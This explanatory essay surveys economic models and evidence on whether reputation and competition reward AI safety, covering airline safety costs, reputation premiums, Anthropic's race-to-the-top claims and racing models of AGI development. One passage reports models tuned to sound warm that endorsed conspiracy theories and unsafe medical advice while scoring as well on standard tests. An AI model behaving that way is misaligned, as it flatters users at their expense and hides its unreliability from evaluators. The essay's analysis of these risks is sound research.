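# Market incentives for AI safety: do reputation and competition reward safer products?

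## What it means for a market to reward safety

Market incentives for AI safety are the commercial reasons a company has to make its AI products less likely to do harm. A developer that sells a safer model may win customers, charge more, raise money more cheaply, or avoid losing business after an accident. But it may also lose customers to a rival while it is still testing, and nobody may notice that its model is safer. People who study the industry disagree about which outcome is typical. This matters for policy because governments have less to add if the market already rewards firms for being careful.

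Much of the evidence and the basic framework come from older products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, describe three outside pressures on a firm to make safe products. The first is the market, where customers avoid products they think are risky or pay less for them, and a reputation for safety can raise sales. The second is liability, under which courts make a firm compensate the people it injures. The third is regulation, which sets safety standards that products must meet before anyone is hurt.

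Market pressure, liability and regulation overlap, so Polinsky and Shavell credit each one only with the safety it adds to the others. On this basis they argue against liability for widely sold products such as drugs and cars, because customers and regulators already watch these products closely, and studies of several of them found no measurable gain in safety from lawsuits. By the same reasoning, the market deserves credit for a firm's care only if courts and regulators would not have brought about the same care without it.

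Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the framework to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They judged that all three pressures existed for AI companies but seemed weaker than in other industries. They also noted that the people who run and staff these companies care about more than profit, and they treated the purely profit-driven firm as a worst case for analysis. The question here is how much safety the market, meaning buyers and investors, brings about on its own.

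### What an accident costs the firm

A firm deciding how careful to be faces two costs that move in opposite directions. The transport economist Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, wrote them down for an airline flight:

expected safety cost = e(S) + (1 − S)D

S is the probability that the flight has no accident, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention to reach that probability, and D is what an accident costs the airline. Prevention means better pilots, more training, rested crews and proper maintenance. Each further gain in safety costs more than the one before, so e(S) rises more and more steeply as S approaches 1. The average accident loss, (1 − S)D, falls in a straight line as S rises. The sum of the two is a U-shaped curve that is lowest where e′(S) = D, the point at which the marginal cost of prevention equals the loss from an accident.

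An airline that is less safe than the low point of the curve could spend a little more on prevention, save more than that in accident losses, and become more attractive to passengers. Savage concludes that no rational airline would stay there, so the low point sets a minimum level of safety even when no passenger asks for it.

The height of the floor depends on D, which covers much more than the wrecked aircraft. Savage includes lost staff time, medical expenses, legally required compensation, higher insurance premiums, the revenue lost when passengers avoid the airline, and the higher cost of capital when investors find its shares less attractive. The lost revenue and higher cost of capital are part of the reputational penalty, which is the business a firm loses after a failure because buyers, lenders or staff trust it less. This penalty excludes fines, damages and repairs, so it doesn't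 include the compensation, which comes from the courts.

An invented firm makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that holding the yearly probability of an accident to p costs $10,000/p. A 10% risk then costs $100,000 a year to maintain, a 1% risk $1 million, and a 0.1% risk $10 million. If each accident costs the firm $100 million, its total expected cost is

10,000/p + 100,000,000p

which is smallest when p² = 10,000/100,000,000, so p = 1%. The firm spends $1 million a year on prevention and loses another $1 million a year, on average, to accidents.

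Suppose the same accident costs society $1 billion, including the firm's own $100 million. Putting $1 billion into the formula gives a best p of about 0.32%, at a prevention cost of about $3.2 million. The firm has no commercial reason to spend that much, because the extra $2.2 million would reduce its own expected losses by only about $0.7 million, even though it would reduce society's by about $6.8 million.

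With this cost curve, prevention spending grows with the square root of D. If a change in public mood doubled the firm's loss per accident, its spending would rise by about 41%, to $1.4 million. The size of the increase depends on the curve, but spending rises with D for any curve with Savage's shape.

Even the best outcome for society leaves the firm with a 0.32% risk of an accident each year, or about one accident every three centuries. Safety costs money, and in a competitive market buyers ultimately pay for it. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, buyers gain from a safer product only if they value the improvement more than the rise in price.

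Real firms depart from the formula in ways that mostly lower the D they act on. They pay for prevention now to avoid accidents at some unknown later date. Savage notes that an airline that becomes careless may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. A company can also misjudge its own product, and Askell and colleagues thought this likely with AI systems, whose failures are hard even for their builders to predict. Finally, a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a company worth $100 million has the same D whether its accident does $100 million of damage or $100 billion.

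D accounts for the least safety a sensible firm will supply. The firm will supply more only if buyers pay for a higher S, and Savage's model gives the condition for that. A passenger choosing between two airlines takes the safer one if avoiding a crash is worth more to her than the difference in fare divided by the difference in crash probability. For example, if the safer ticket costs $10 more and lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million, she should buy it if she values avoiding a crash at more than $10 million. She can make this comparison only if she knows both probabilities. Whether a market rewards safety therefore depends on what raises or lowers D, and on whether buyers can recognise a higher S and will pay for it.

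### Where the rest of the loss goes

In the example, the firm does not bear $900 million of the harm from each accident. Some of that harm may fall on people who had no dealings with the firm. Economists call this an externality, a cost that the price leaves out because it falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues give the case of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault. A failed brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car, and a pedestrian who was never going to buy a Volkswagen cannot punish the company by refusing to buy one.

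The remainder may fall on the firm's own customers if they cannot tell that the product was at fault or that a rival's was better. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. For example, a car owner can see that the engine runs again after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists repairs, medical treatment and software among the main examples.

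An AI model is partly a credence good, because customers can judge some of its qualities by using it but not others. A programmer finds out within days whether a model writes useful code, but rare failures are hard to judge from use. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a customer who uses it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous failures. With a model ten times safer, the chance is about 99%. Most customers of either model will therefore have no dangerous failures to report.

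### Who bears the harm from AI

Whether a harm enters a developer's D depends largely on whether it falls on the user, the company that deployed the system, outsiders, or society at large.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, which harms the user. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the difference.

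*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates harm to the deploying company with a hypothetical travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the reputation of the agency, which is a downstream firm, meaning a company that builds its own service on someone else's model. The model provider, which trained the model and sells access to it, may escape blame.

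When a customer uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of someone without consent, the customer gets what they wanted, but the harm falls on a person who is not a customer. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't include the harm to its victims.

The last group is everyone, including people not yet born. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argues that developers of AI powerful enough to automate the whole economy stand to gain trillions of dollars, while a loss of control that killed people on a vast scale would leave nobody to hold them liable. But Askell and colleagues argue that a disaster that large would also harm the company and its customers, so the company has some incentive to prevent it, though probably too little.

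It is hard to measure how often each group is harmed. The most direct attempt is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which examined 499 incidents from two public databases, all involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded by hand who was harmed and what went wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases, many of them deepfakes. When the people or organisations harmed had used or built the system, the usual cause was hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. A developer worried about sales therefore has a clearer reason to reduce hallucination than to stop deepfakes.

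The count has weaknesses, several of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Newspapers often cover deepfakes, so the databases probably contain too many of them. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, hardly appear, and those may fall mostly on users. Where a report left the outcome unclear, the coders assumed the worst plausible one. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, covering AI of all kinds, found the opposite, with the great majority harming the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between generative and older AI, which is plausible. But the earlier study also used language models to classify incidents, so some of the gap may come from method. The safest reading is that a large share of reported harm from generative AI falls on non-customers, though the exact share is unknown.

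### Who does the rewarding

The market includes several kinds of people, who have different reasons to care about safety. A consumer who pays for a chatbot is personally harmed by its bad advice, but has little ability to test the chatbot and little bargaining power if it fails.

A business buyer can suffer losses from accidents itself, which gives the provider a second way to be paid for safety. In Tsoy's economic model, the provider bears none of the accident losses directly, but it can still profit from safety because a buyer, such as the travel agency in Tsoy's example, would pay more for an AI model that is less likely to embarrass it. However, the provider and buyer bargain over the fee, so the provider collects only part of what the improvement is worth to its customers and may invest too little. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

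Business buyers demand safety from sellers only to avoid losses they expect to bear themselves. The same is true of public bodies. Askell and colleagues observe that when a court system buys software to assess defendants before trial, a biased result harms the accused more than the court system.

Investors may never use the product, and they care about an accident to the extent that it will reduce profits. A fall in the share price therefore largely reflects what they expect customers, courts and regulators to do next. Investors can penalize the firm sooner, by raising its cost of capital before customers leave. They have little financial reason to penalize it for harm that nobody else will.

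### Safer than last year, or safer than rivals

Markets may reward a product for becoming safer over time but not for being safer than its competitors, or the reverse. Savage observes that airlines and their trade bodies gladly advertise how much safer flying has become over the decades, yet an airline almost never claims to be safer than another airline. Statistical comparisons usually find no difference in safety between similar carriers in the same region.

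Products can become safer over time without any market reward. If better tools cut the invented firm's cost of prevention to a quarter, from $10,000/p to $2,500/p, and D stays at $100 million, the firm now chooses a risk of 0.5% and spends $500,000. It has halved both its accident rate and its safety budget, though no customer has paid more or switched from a rival. A developer whose new model refuses more dangerous requests than the old one may be in the same position. To tell whether buyers influenced the improvement, we would need to know whether the developer would have lost business without it.

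Conversely, a developer may win cautious customers by offering the safest model on the market in a year when every model, including its own, has become more dangerous.

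## The view that reputation makes safety pay

Daniela and Dario Amodei, among the best-known people to argue that safety already pays in AI, run Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models and earns most of its revenue from businesses. The siblings founded the company in 2021 with five other former OpenAI employees.

When a student interviewer at Stanford's business school asked Daniela Amodei about the tension between safety and revenue, she disputed the premise. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published for the school, Amodei argues that businesses are risk averse and that none of them wants Claude to hallucinate more or produce harmful answers. In her view, safety and revenue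 did not conflict at all until recently.

Her brother thinks companies that sell to consumers tend to end up making money from users' attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make the product addictive (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). Businesses "value trust and reliability," he told Kahn, so a company that sells to them has incentives closer to safety.

Other defenders of this view cite older markets. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety, and many customers pay extra for it, so competition doesn't always make products less safe. But these customers are mostly protecting themselves or their own children, so the comparison works best for AI failures that hurt the customer.

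### The race to the top

Dario Amodei also claims that one firm's success with safer practices pushes rivals across the industry to adopt them, an effect known as the race to the top. The firm first has to show that it can take a precaution and still compete. Amodei says that regulation, recruitment and, sometimes, customers' views then push rivals to follow. Regulators can see that the precaution is practical, researchers who care about it prefer to work at firms that take it, and some customers begin to ask other suppliers for it.

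The leading firm has to be successful, since few rivals would copy a losing company. This is part of the case for a safety-minded company building powerful models at all. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei hopes Anthropic's growing importance will help him influence the industry's direction.

His main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to measure dangerous abilities in its models and to tighten security and limits on use as those abilities grow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that the other companies followed within a few months. If so, rivals imitated Anthropic, but it is much less clear that they did so because of customers. They may have wanted to reassure governments or their own staff. Publishing a policy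 is also far easier than following it when doing so could delay a launch.

The other examples he gave at the same event fit the commercial argument less well. Anthropic paid a team to study the inner workings of models for about four years before the work had any commercial value. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, it also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, which he thought had "real commercial consequences." Both decisions suggest the founders were willing to lose money for safety, which is different from safety making money. But he was answering the charge that Anthropic's mission is just marketing, so he had a reason to pick costly examples.

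Both founders qualify the claim. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Dario Amodei's concern, while he was at OpenAI, that market incentives could undermine safety. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he now finds it difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that the tension is now about time, because customers want the newest model at once and Anthropic may want longer to understand its risks. Customers who want a safe product may therefore still be unwilling to wait for it.

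### Why a good name needs a price above cost

Long before language models were sold, economists asked when reputation keeps a seller honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market where no courts enforce promises, managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. But buyers share everything they learn with each other, so if a firm cheats one of them, they all know by the next purchase and none of them buys from it again.

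Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing every customer forever can fail to keep a firm honest. Competition normally pushes the price down to the cost of production. At that price, an honest firm earns no more than it could in another business, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by making the cheapest version, selling it once at the price of the good one, and moving to another business. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for quality they don't expect to get. The good product disappears, even though people would pay what it costs to make.

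The solution is to set the price above cost. A firm then keeps earning extra profit unless buyers discover that it has cheated. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour. The firm keeps its promise if the future profits it would lose are worth more to it today than the gain from cheating.

High profits usually attract new firms that undercut the old ones. In this model, undercutting fails because buyers who know what quality costs take a low price as evidence of low quality. New firms compete instead by spending on things they could not resell, such as a sign with the firm's name on it or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler liken this spending to collateral, since the firm loses what it spent if customers leave. Buyers can infer from an expensive campaign, whatever its content, that the firm has a lot to lose. Though Amodei did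 not claim it, Anthropic's early research may have had a similar commercial use, since the company couldn't recover the money it spent if customers stopped trusting it.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), calculated how far above cost the price has to be:

price = c + r(c − c₀)

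Here c is the cost of making the good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the law allows, and r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. Suppose a safe product costs $100 to make, the worst legal version costs $60, and customers buy once a year at an interest rate of 10%. The price has to be $104, because a firm that cheats saves $40 once but loses the extra $4 a year, which is worth exactly $40 if it would have continued forever.

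An extra $4 is enough only if customers learn the truth within a year. If it takes them five years, the extra rises to about $24 by Shapiro's formula. He also considers qualities that buyers may not detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If customers have a 2% chance each year of detecting a cut in quality, the extra has to be $200, so a product that costs $100 to make has to sell for $300. At that price, many buyers would settle for something worse or buy nothing.

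A stricter legal minimum reduces the extra. If the worst legal version cost $80 to make, cheating would save only $20, and each of the figures above would halve. So regulation can make reputation work better, whereas Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that one pressure reduces the need for the others.

Even when reputation works, customers reward this year's quality only in later years. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

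### When cutting safety does not pay

A simplified version of these models can describe an AI developer. Suppose the developer earns a profit of π every year and discounts future money at a rate r. Its future profits are then worth π/r today. For example, at a discount rate of 10%, a profit of $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion today.

The developer is thinking about cutting safety, which would save it s this year. There is a probability q that customers find out during the year. If they do, the firm loses a share φ of all its later profit, which is a loss of φπ/r. Its expected loss is q times that amount. Cutting safety therefore does not pay if

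s ≤ qφπ/r

The same condition holds for a firm that plans to keep cutting until customers find out, because it faces the same choice every year. The loss φπ/r is the reputational penalty, one part of the accident cost D in Savage's formula. But customers can also impose it without an accident, for instance after an independent test or a leak.

If π is $1 billion, r is 10% and φ is 1, every customer leaves for good once a safety cut is discovered. A 50% yearly chance of discovery then deters any cut that saves up to $5 billion a year. That is five times the firm's yearly profit, so it is hard to imagine a cut that would tempt it. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the limit falls to $200 million. If the firm would also lose only 10% of its later profit, the limit falls to $20 million, and a developer might well save more than that by shortening its tests.

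Rearranging the condition gives the yearly profit needed to keep a firm careful, rs/(qφ). For the $40 saving in the earlier example, that profit is Shapiro's $4 if discovery is certain and $200 if the yearly chance of discovery is 2%.

The condition covers only cuts that the firm knows it is making, not honest misjudgements of its own model.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

The condition multiplies its terms, so a very low value for one can cancel out high values for the rest. For reputation to make safety pay, customers must buy repeatedly, notice carelessness, blame the right firm and then stop buying from it. The firm must also care about long-term profits, and its profits must depend on trust.

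**Repeat sales** are the easiest condition to defend. A family may keep a car for ten years, but a business pays for an AI model by the month or by the request, and can often send its next request to another company. Klein and Leffler found that cheating is less of a problem when customers buy more often.

Kahn describes business customers who already divide their work among suppliers. The design software company Figma built one product on Claude and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some work in Excel and PowerPoint because Claude did it better. These companies chose on performance, but customers that are able to switch suppliers can also do so for better safety.

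**Detection.** Anthropic's executives are most convincing where safety and reliability are the same thing. Kate Jensen, who heads its Americas business, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely hallucinate. Customers can check much of this in their daily work, so q may be high for failures of this kind.

Outside testers can raise q too. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure, and Kahn adds that independent safety tests support that view.

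Customers have more trouble detecting carelessness about rare and severe failures. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If the developer's own researchers can miss a dangerous ability, a customer has little chance of knowing that those researchers stopped looking too soon. For this kind of carelessness, a q of 2% may be too high, though the figure is only an illustration.

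Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer people leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. Reputation could reward safety in products like AI models in the same way, but this depends on worse firms having more dissatisfied customers, and rare failures leave very few customers dissatisfied.

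Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made the product. They note that if buyers don't know, poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. Something similar could happen if an AI accident damaged trust in the whole industry. Careful developers would then lose sales along with the careless one, instead of gaining its customers.

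Optimists reply that a downstream firm with angry customers has good reason to name its supplier. When Anysphere raised the price of its coding tool, Cursor, in 2025, it partly blamed Anthropic, whose models it relied on heavily. That dispute was about money, but a firm embarrassed by a model's dangerous answer would have the same motive to blame its supplier. This partly answers Tsoy's concern that the model provider may escape blame, but it doesn't apply when a criminal misuses a model and nobody can tell which model it was.

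Klein and Leffler's model makes the strong assumption that customers who leave never return. Suppose every customer left the $1 billion firm but came back after three years. The firm would lose about $2.5 billion in present value instead of $10 billion. With a 2% chance of discovery, the largest saving from skimping on safety that this loss could deter would fall from $200 million to about $50 million.

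Easy switching helps with repeat sales, but it is also a problem because customers who leave can return in a day when the firm releases the best model on the market. Klein and Leffler add that cheating becomes more profitable when buyers forget or when new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. AI has had many new buyers in recent years.

Daniela Amodei cites social media companies as a warning to AI developers. She says they aimed for rapid growth without thinking through harms such as eating disorders among teenage girls. She also notes how quickly they grew and how many people adopted their products. It seems that a company can anger the public without losing many users.

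Expected growth strengthens the case that reputation makes safety pay. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting demand to rise has more to lose by cheating now, so a smaller premium will keep it honest. If the $1 billion profit were to grow by 5% a year, the firm's future profits would be worth $20 billion, and a 2% chance of discovery would deter safety cuts that saved up to $400 million. Anthropic was still losing money in 2025, when it told investors that it could bring in $70 billion in revenue in 2028, so most of what it had to lose lay in the future.

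But a developer that is short of cash, or expects a rival to overtake it soon, will put little weight on distant profits. At a discount rate of 40%, the same firm's future profits are worth $2.5 billion, and the limit is back to $50 million.

Reputation can't keep a firm honest if everyone knows in advance which year will be its last. In that year the firm has no later sales to lose, so no premium is enough to deter it from cheating. Buyers expect this and won't pay extra in the final year, which leaves the firm nothing to protect in the year before, and so on back to the present. Klein and Leffler say that reputation can survive if buyers know that the firm will close but not when. AI developers have no known closing date. But a company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead might behave as if it had one, because its customers would have nowhere else to go.

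Rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude in late 2025, according to Kahn, so Anthropic seemed to have a higher price to protect. But Kahn attributes customers' willingness to pay it mainly to performance, because most businesses will accept a higher price for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. Such customers might stay even if they learned that the developer had neglected a safeguard against weapons misuse. In that case, the threat is weak because φ is small, even though π is large.

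Cheaper AI models also attract buyers in a way that Klein and Leffler's model rules out. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told Kahn that a coding tool IBM was building needed Claude to be good enough, but would probably have cost too much with Claude alone, so IBM combined Claude with other models. A buyer who treated every low price as a warning about quality would not have done this. Kahn expects price to matter more if the gap in performance narrows.

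Rogerson's more hopeful result is that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. Training a leading model is a very large fixed cost.

If the race to the top succeeded, Anthropic's rivals would match its precautions, and Anthropic could no longer win customers by being safer. It could still have an incentive to stay careful. The premium in these models is a margin over cost, so several equally careful firms can all earn it, and each would lose it by becoming careless. But if those firms cut their prices until the margin was gone, they would lose this incentive.

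## The view that competition makes launches less safe

AI developers compete on when they launch as well as on price. A developer that launches before its rivals may keep many of the customers it wins, but safety testing delays the launch. The argument that competition makes AI less safe rests mainly on this delay, so it can hold even if developers are conscientious and customers care about safety. A firm that would test for another six months without competitors may stop sooner when a rival is about to launch.

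Askell and colleagues made this argument about AI companies in 2019. Regulation was one of the pressures they found weaker in AI, because few rules targeted it and companies could generally move abroad to avoid strict ones. They also considered that AI progress might come in sudden leaps, which could give one company a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

Being first can bring lasting benefits. The leader may patent its inventions or keep them secret, its customers may find it hard to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. If second place is worth much less than first, each firm has a reason to move money and time from safety to speed. This lowers its rivals' chances of winning, so they do the same. When each firm cuts safety because it expects its rivals to, the competition is called a race to the bottom. In the extreme case, firms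 keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk.

Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every firm would be better off if they were all careful, yet each expects to gain by being careless. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war hurts firms but gives their customers lower prices. A race to the bottom on safety hurts both the firms and the public.

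### Two firms and a safety test

For example, suppose two AI developers compete for a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can finish its safety tests or skip them and launch early. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one launches early, it takes 80%. Accidents cost a firm that skips the tests $1 billion on average. The table gives the firm's profit and then its rival's, in billions of dollars.

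| | Rival finishes tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm finishes tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm skips tests** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

The firm earns $2 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both skip them and earn $4 billion each, instead of the $5 billion each would earn if both finished them. With no rival, the firm would earn $10 billion by finishing the tests and $9 billion by skipping them, so it would finish them.

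Askell and colleagues give a general condition for a firm to be careful:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Here p is the firm's estimate of the probability that its rival is careful. The firm earns a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if neither is careful. So a firm is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival more to be careful, if a or b is higher, or if c or d is lower.

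In the example, finishing the tests becomes the better choice if accidents from skipping them cost more than $3 billion instead of $1 billion, or if an early launch wins less than 60% of the market instead of 80%. Trusting the rival doesn't help by itself, because skipping the tests is more profitable even if the rival is certain to finish its own.

Trust matters more when the firms expect to compete again. Suppose that if both finish their tests now, they will keep doing so in later rounds, and that this future cooperation is worth an extra $3 billion to each of them today. Then a rises from 5 to 8, and a firm does better by finishing its tests if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to finish too. Askell and colleagues warn that a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it is, but they add that rivals may be unable to tell whether a firm has kept its word.

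Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. The first firm to build AGI gains a great deal if no catastrophe follows, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

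If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda says in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else.

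A firm might race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by winning. Suppose it would gain $300 billion from building AGI safely and lose $1 trillion if AGI caused a catastrophe, whoever builds it. If the first AGI has a 30% chance of causing one, being first is worth 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −$90 billion. Letting a rival build an equally risky AGI is worth −$300 billion. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather do so itself. These figures are invented, but the reasoning may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support rules that slow down every firm.

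Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious, publicly funded project could also encourage private developers to be more careful.

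One firm can slow the race by itself if its rivals believe its promise to go slowly, since they then have less reason to hurry. This resembles Amodei's race to the top, but here the rivals slow down because the competitive threat is weaker, without needing pressure from customers or regulators.

The finding that more firms mean more danger depends on how the race is modelled. Polborn had reached a different result a year earlier. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer chooses x, which is higher the fewer restrictions it puts on its technology. Its expected payoff is

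(1 − F) × (its xᵅ ÷ the sum of every developer's xᵅ) × π − F

F, the probability of a catastrophe, depends only on the developer with the fewest restrictions. The fraction is the developer's chance of winning, and α measures how strongly a technical advantage affects who wins. π is the value of winning, on a scale where each developer loses 1 in a catastrophe.

A developer that is stricter than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because F depends on the least restricted technology. So in equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, and the developer that values winning most determines which levels can last. If α is high enough, they drop all restrictions, even if they care far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

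But in Polborn's 2025 model, two competitors can be more dangerous than ten. A developer's benefit from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, about 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more developers. The pattern holds if winning is worth little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. A merger policy that reduced ten developers to two would therefore make the race safer in the 2026 model but could make it more dangerous in Polborn's. In both models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer.

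### Launching first or letting a rival go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two identical firms deciding when to launch a product whose safety is uncertain. Each firm can launch now, or test for one period and then decide whether to launch. A launch reveals whether the product is safe. A firm withdraws an unsafe product after one period, which prevents further harm.

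Suppose selling a safe product to the whole market earns a firm $1 billion per period. Each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case selling it to the whole market costs the firm $10 billion. An immediate launch to the whole market therefore loses $100 million on average (0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion). If testing detects every unsafe product, the firms would make the most money together if both waited.

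A firm that launches alone, however, gets a head start. If its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market after its rival arrives, where k is more than half. With perfect testing, the gain from the head start is

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

as a fraction of the $1 billion. Here λ is the probability that a product is unsafe, and δ is the weight the firm gives to second-period profits. The similarity of the two products' risks is ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The two terms in the middle multiply to the probability that both products are safe. The head start matters only in that case, because otherwise the firms don't compete in the second period.

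If δ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, both products are safe with a probability of 85.5%. The outcome then depends on k:

- At 70%, the head start is worth $171 million, which exceeds the $100 million loss. Both firms launch at once, although each would earn more if both waited.
- At 60%, it is worth about $86 million. A firm now launches early only if it expects its rival to, because two firms that launch together split the market and lose only $50 million each. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.
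- At 55%, it is worth about $43 million, and both firms wait.

Similar products make the race more likely because, if one is safe, the other probably is too. Each firm then expects to face a rival later and has more to gain from winning customers first. For example, if k is 62%, the head start is worth about $97 million when the risks are unrelated and $108 million when they are identical. The $100 million loss lies between these values, so the similarity is enough to make launching immediately the best choice whatever the rival does. Choi and colleagues think such similarity is realistic, since developers increasingly build AI systems in the same way.

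Competition can also make firms launch too late for their own good, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. Suppose testing misses one unsafe product in five, the two risks are identical, the chance that the products are unsafe is 12%, k is 55%, and the other figures are unchanged. If both firms launch now, each expects to earn $280 million over the two periods, because they learn from the launch whether to continue. If both wait, each expects $224 million. If only one launches, it expects $164 million, while the firm that waits expects $396 million. Each firm therefore expects to earn more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait, even though both would expect to earn more if they both launched now.

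Firms tend to race when the risk is moderate and the head start is large. They tend to wait for each other when the risk is higher, the head start is smaller and the products are similar enough for one firm's experience to inform the other. At very high risk, no firm launches early, with or without competition. Greater similarity between products usually strengthens whichever problem the market already has, racing or waiting.

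Waiting may reduce the firms' combined profits but still be good for the public. Choi and colleagues show that society is best off if neither firm launches in the first period, provided that an unsafe product would do enough damage to society and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first.

The firms in this model choose when to launch but can't spend money to make their products safer, a limitation Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include such spending in their model. Both papers derive incentives from assumptions, so neither is evidence of how often developers actually launch too soon.

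### Does cutting corners make a firm weaker?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would cause a catastrophe, reject the hope that reckless companies will also be badly run and so lose to careful ones. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website.

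Yudkowsky and Soares's main examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. They say Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the plane's flight control system and downplayed them. In their view, both companies were under pressure to bring powerful products to market sooner and more cheaply than their rivals. Both companies are still very large, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is not obvious that a culture of cutting corners has made them less competitive, even after large settlements and damage to their brands.

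The survival of Volkswagen and Boeing is weak evidence that cutting corners helps a company compete. A fair test would compare careless firms with careful ones and include those that went out of business. Both companies might also have done better if they had been honest, and Boeing's losses can be measured. Their examples show that a company can survive a safety scandal, so a careful developer can't count on a careless rival going out of business.

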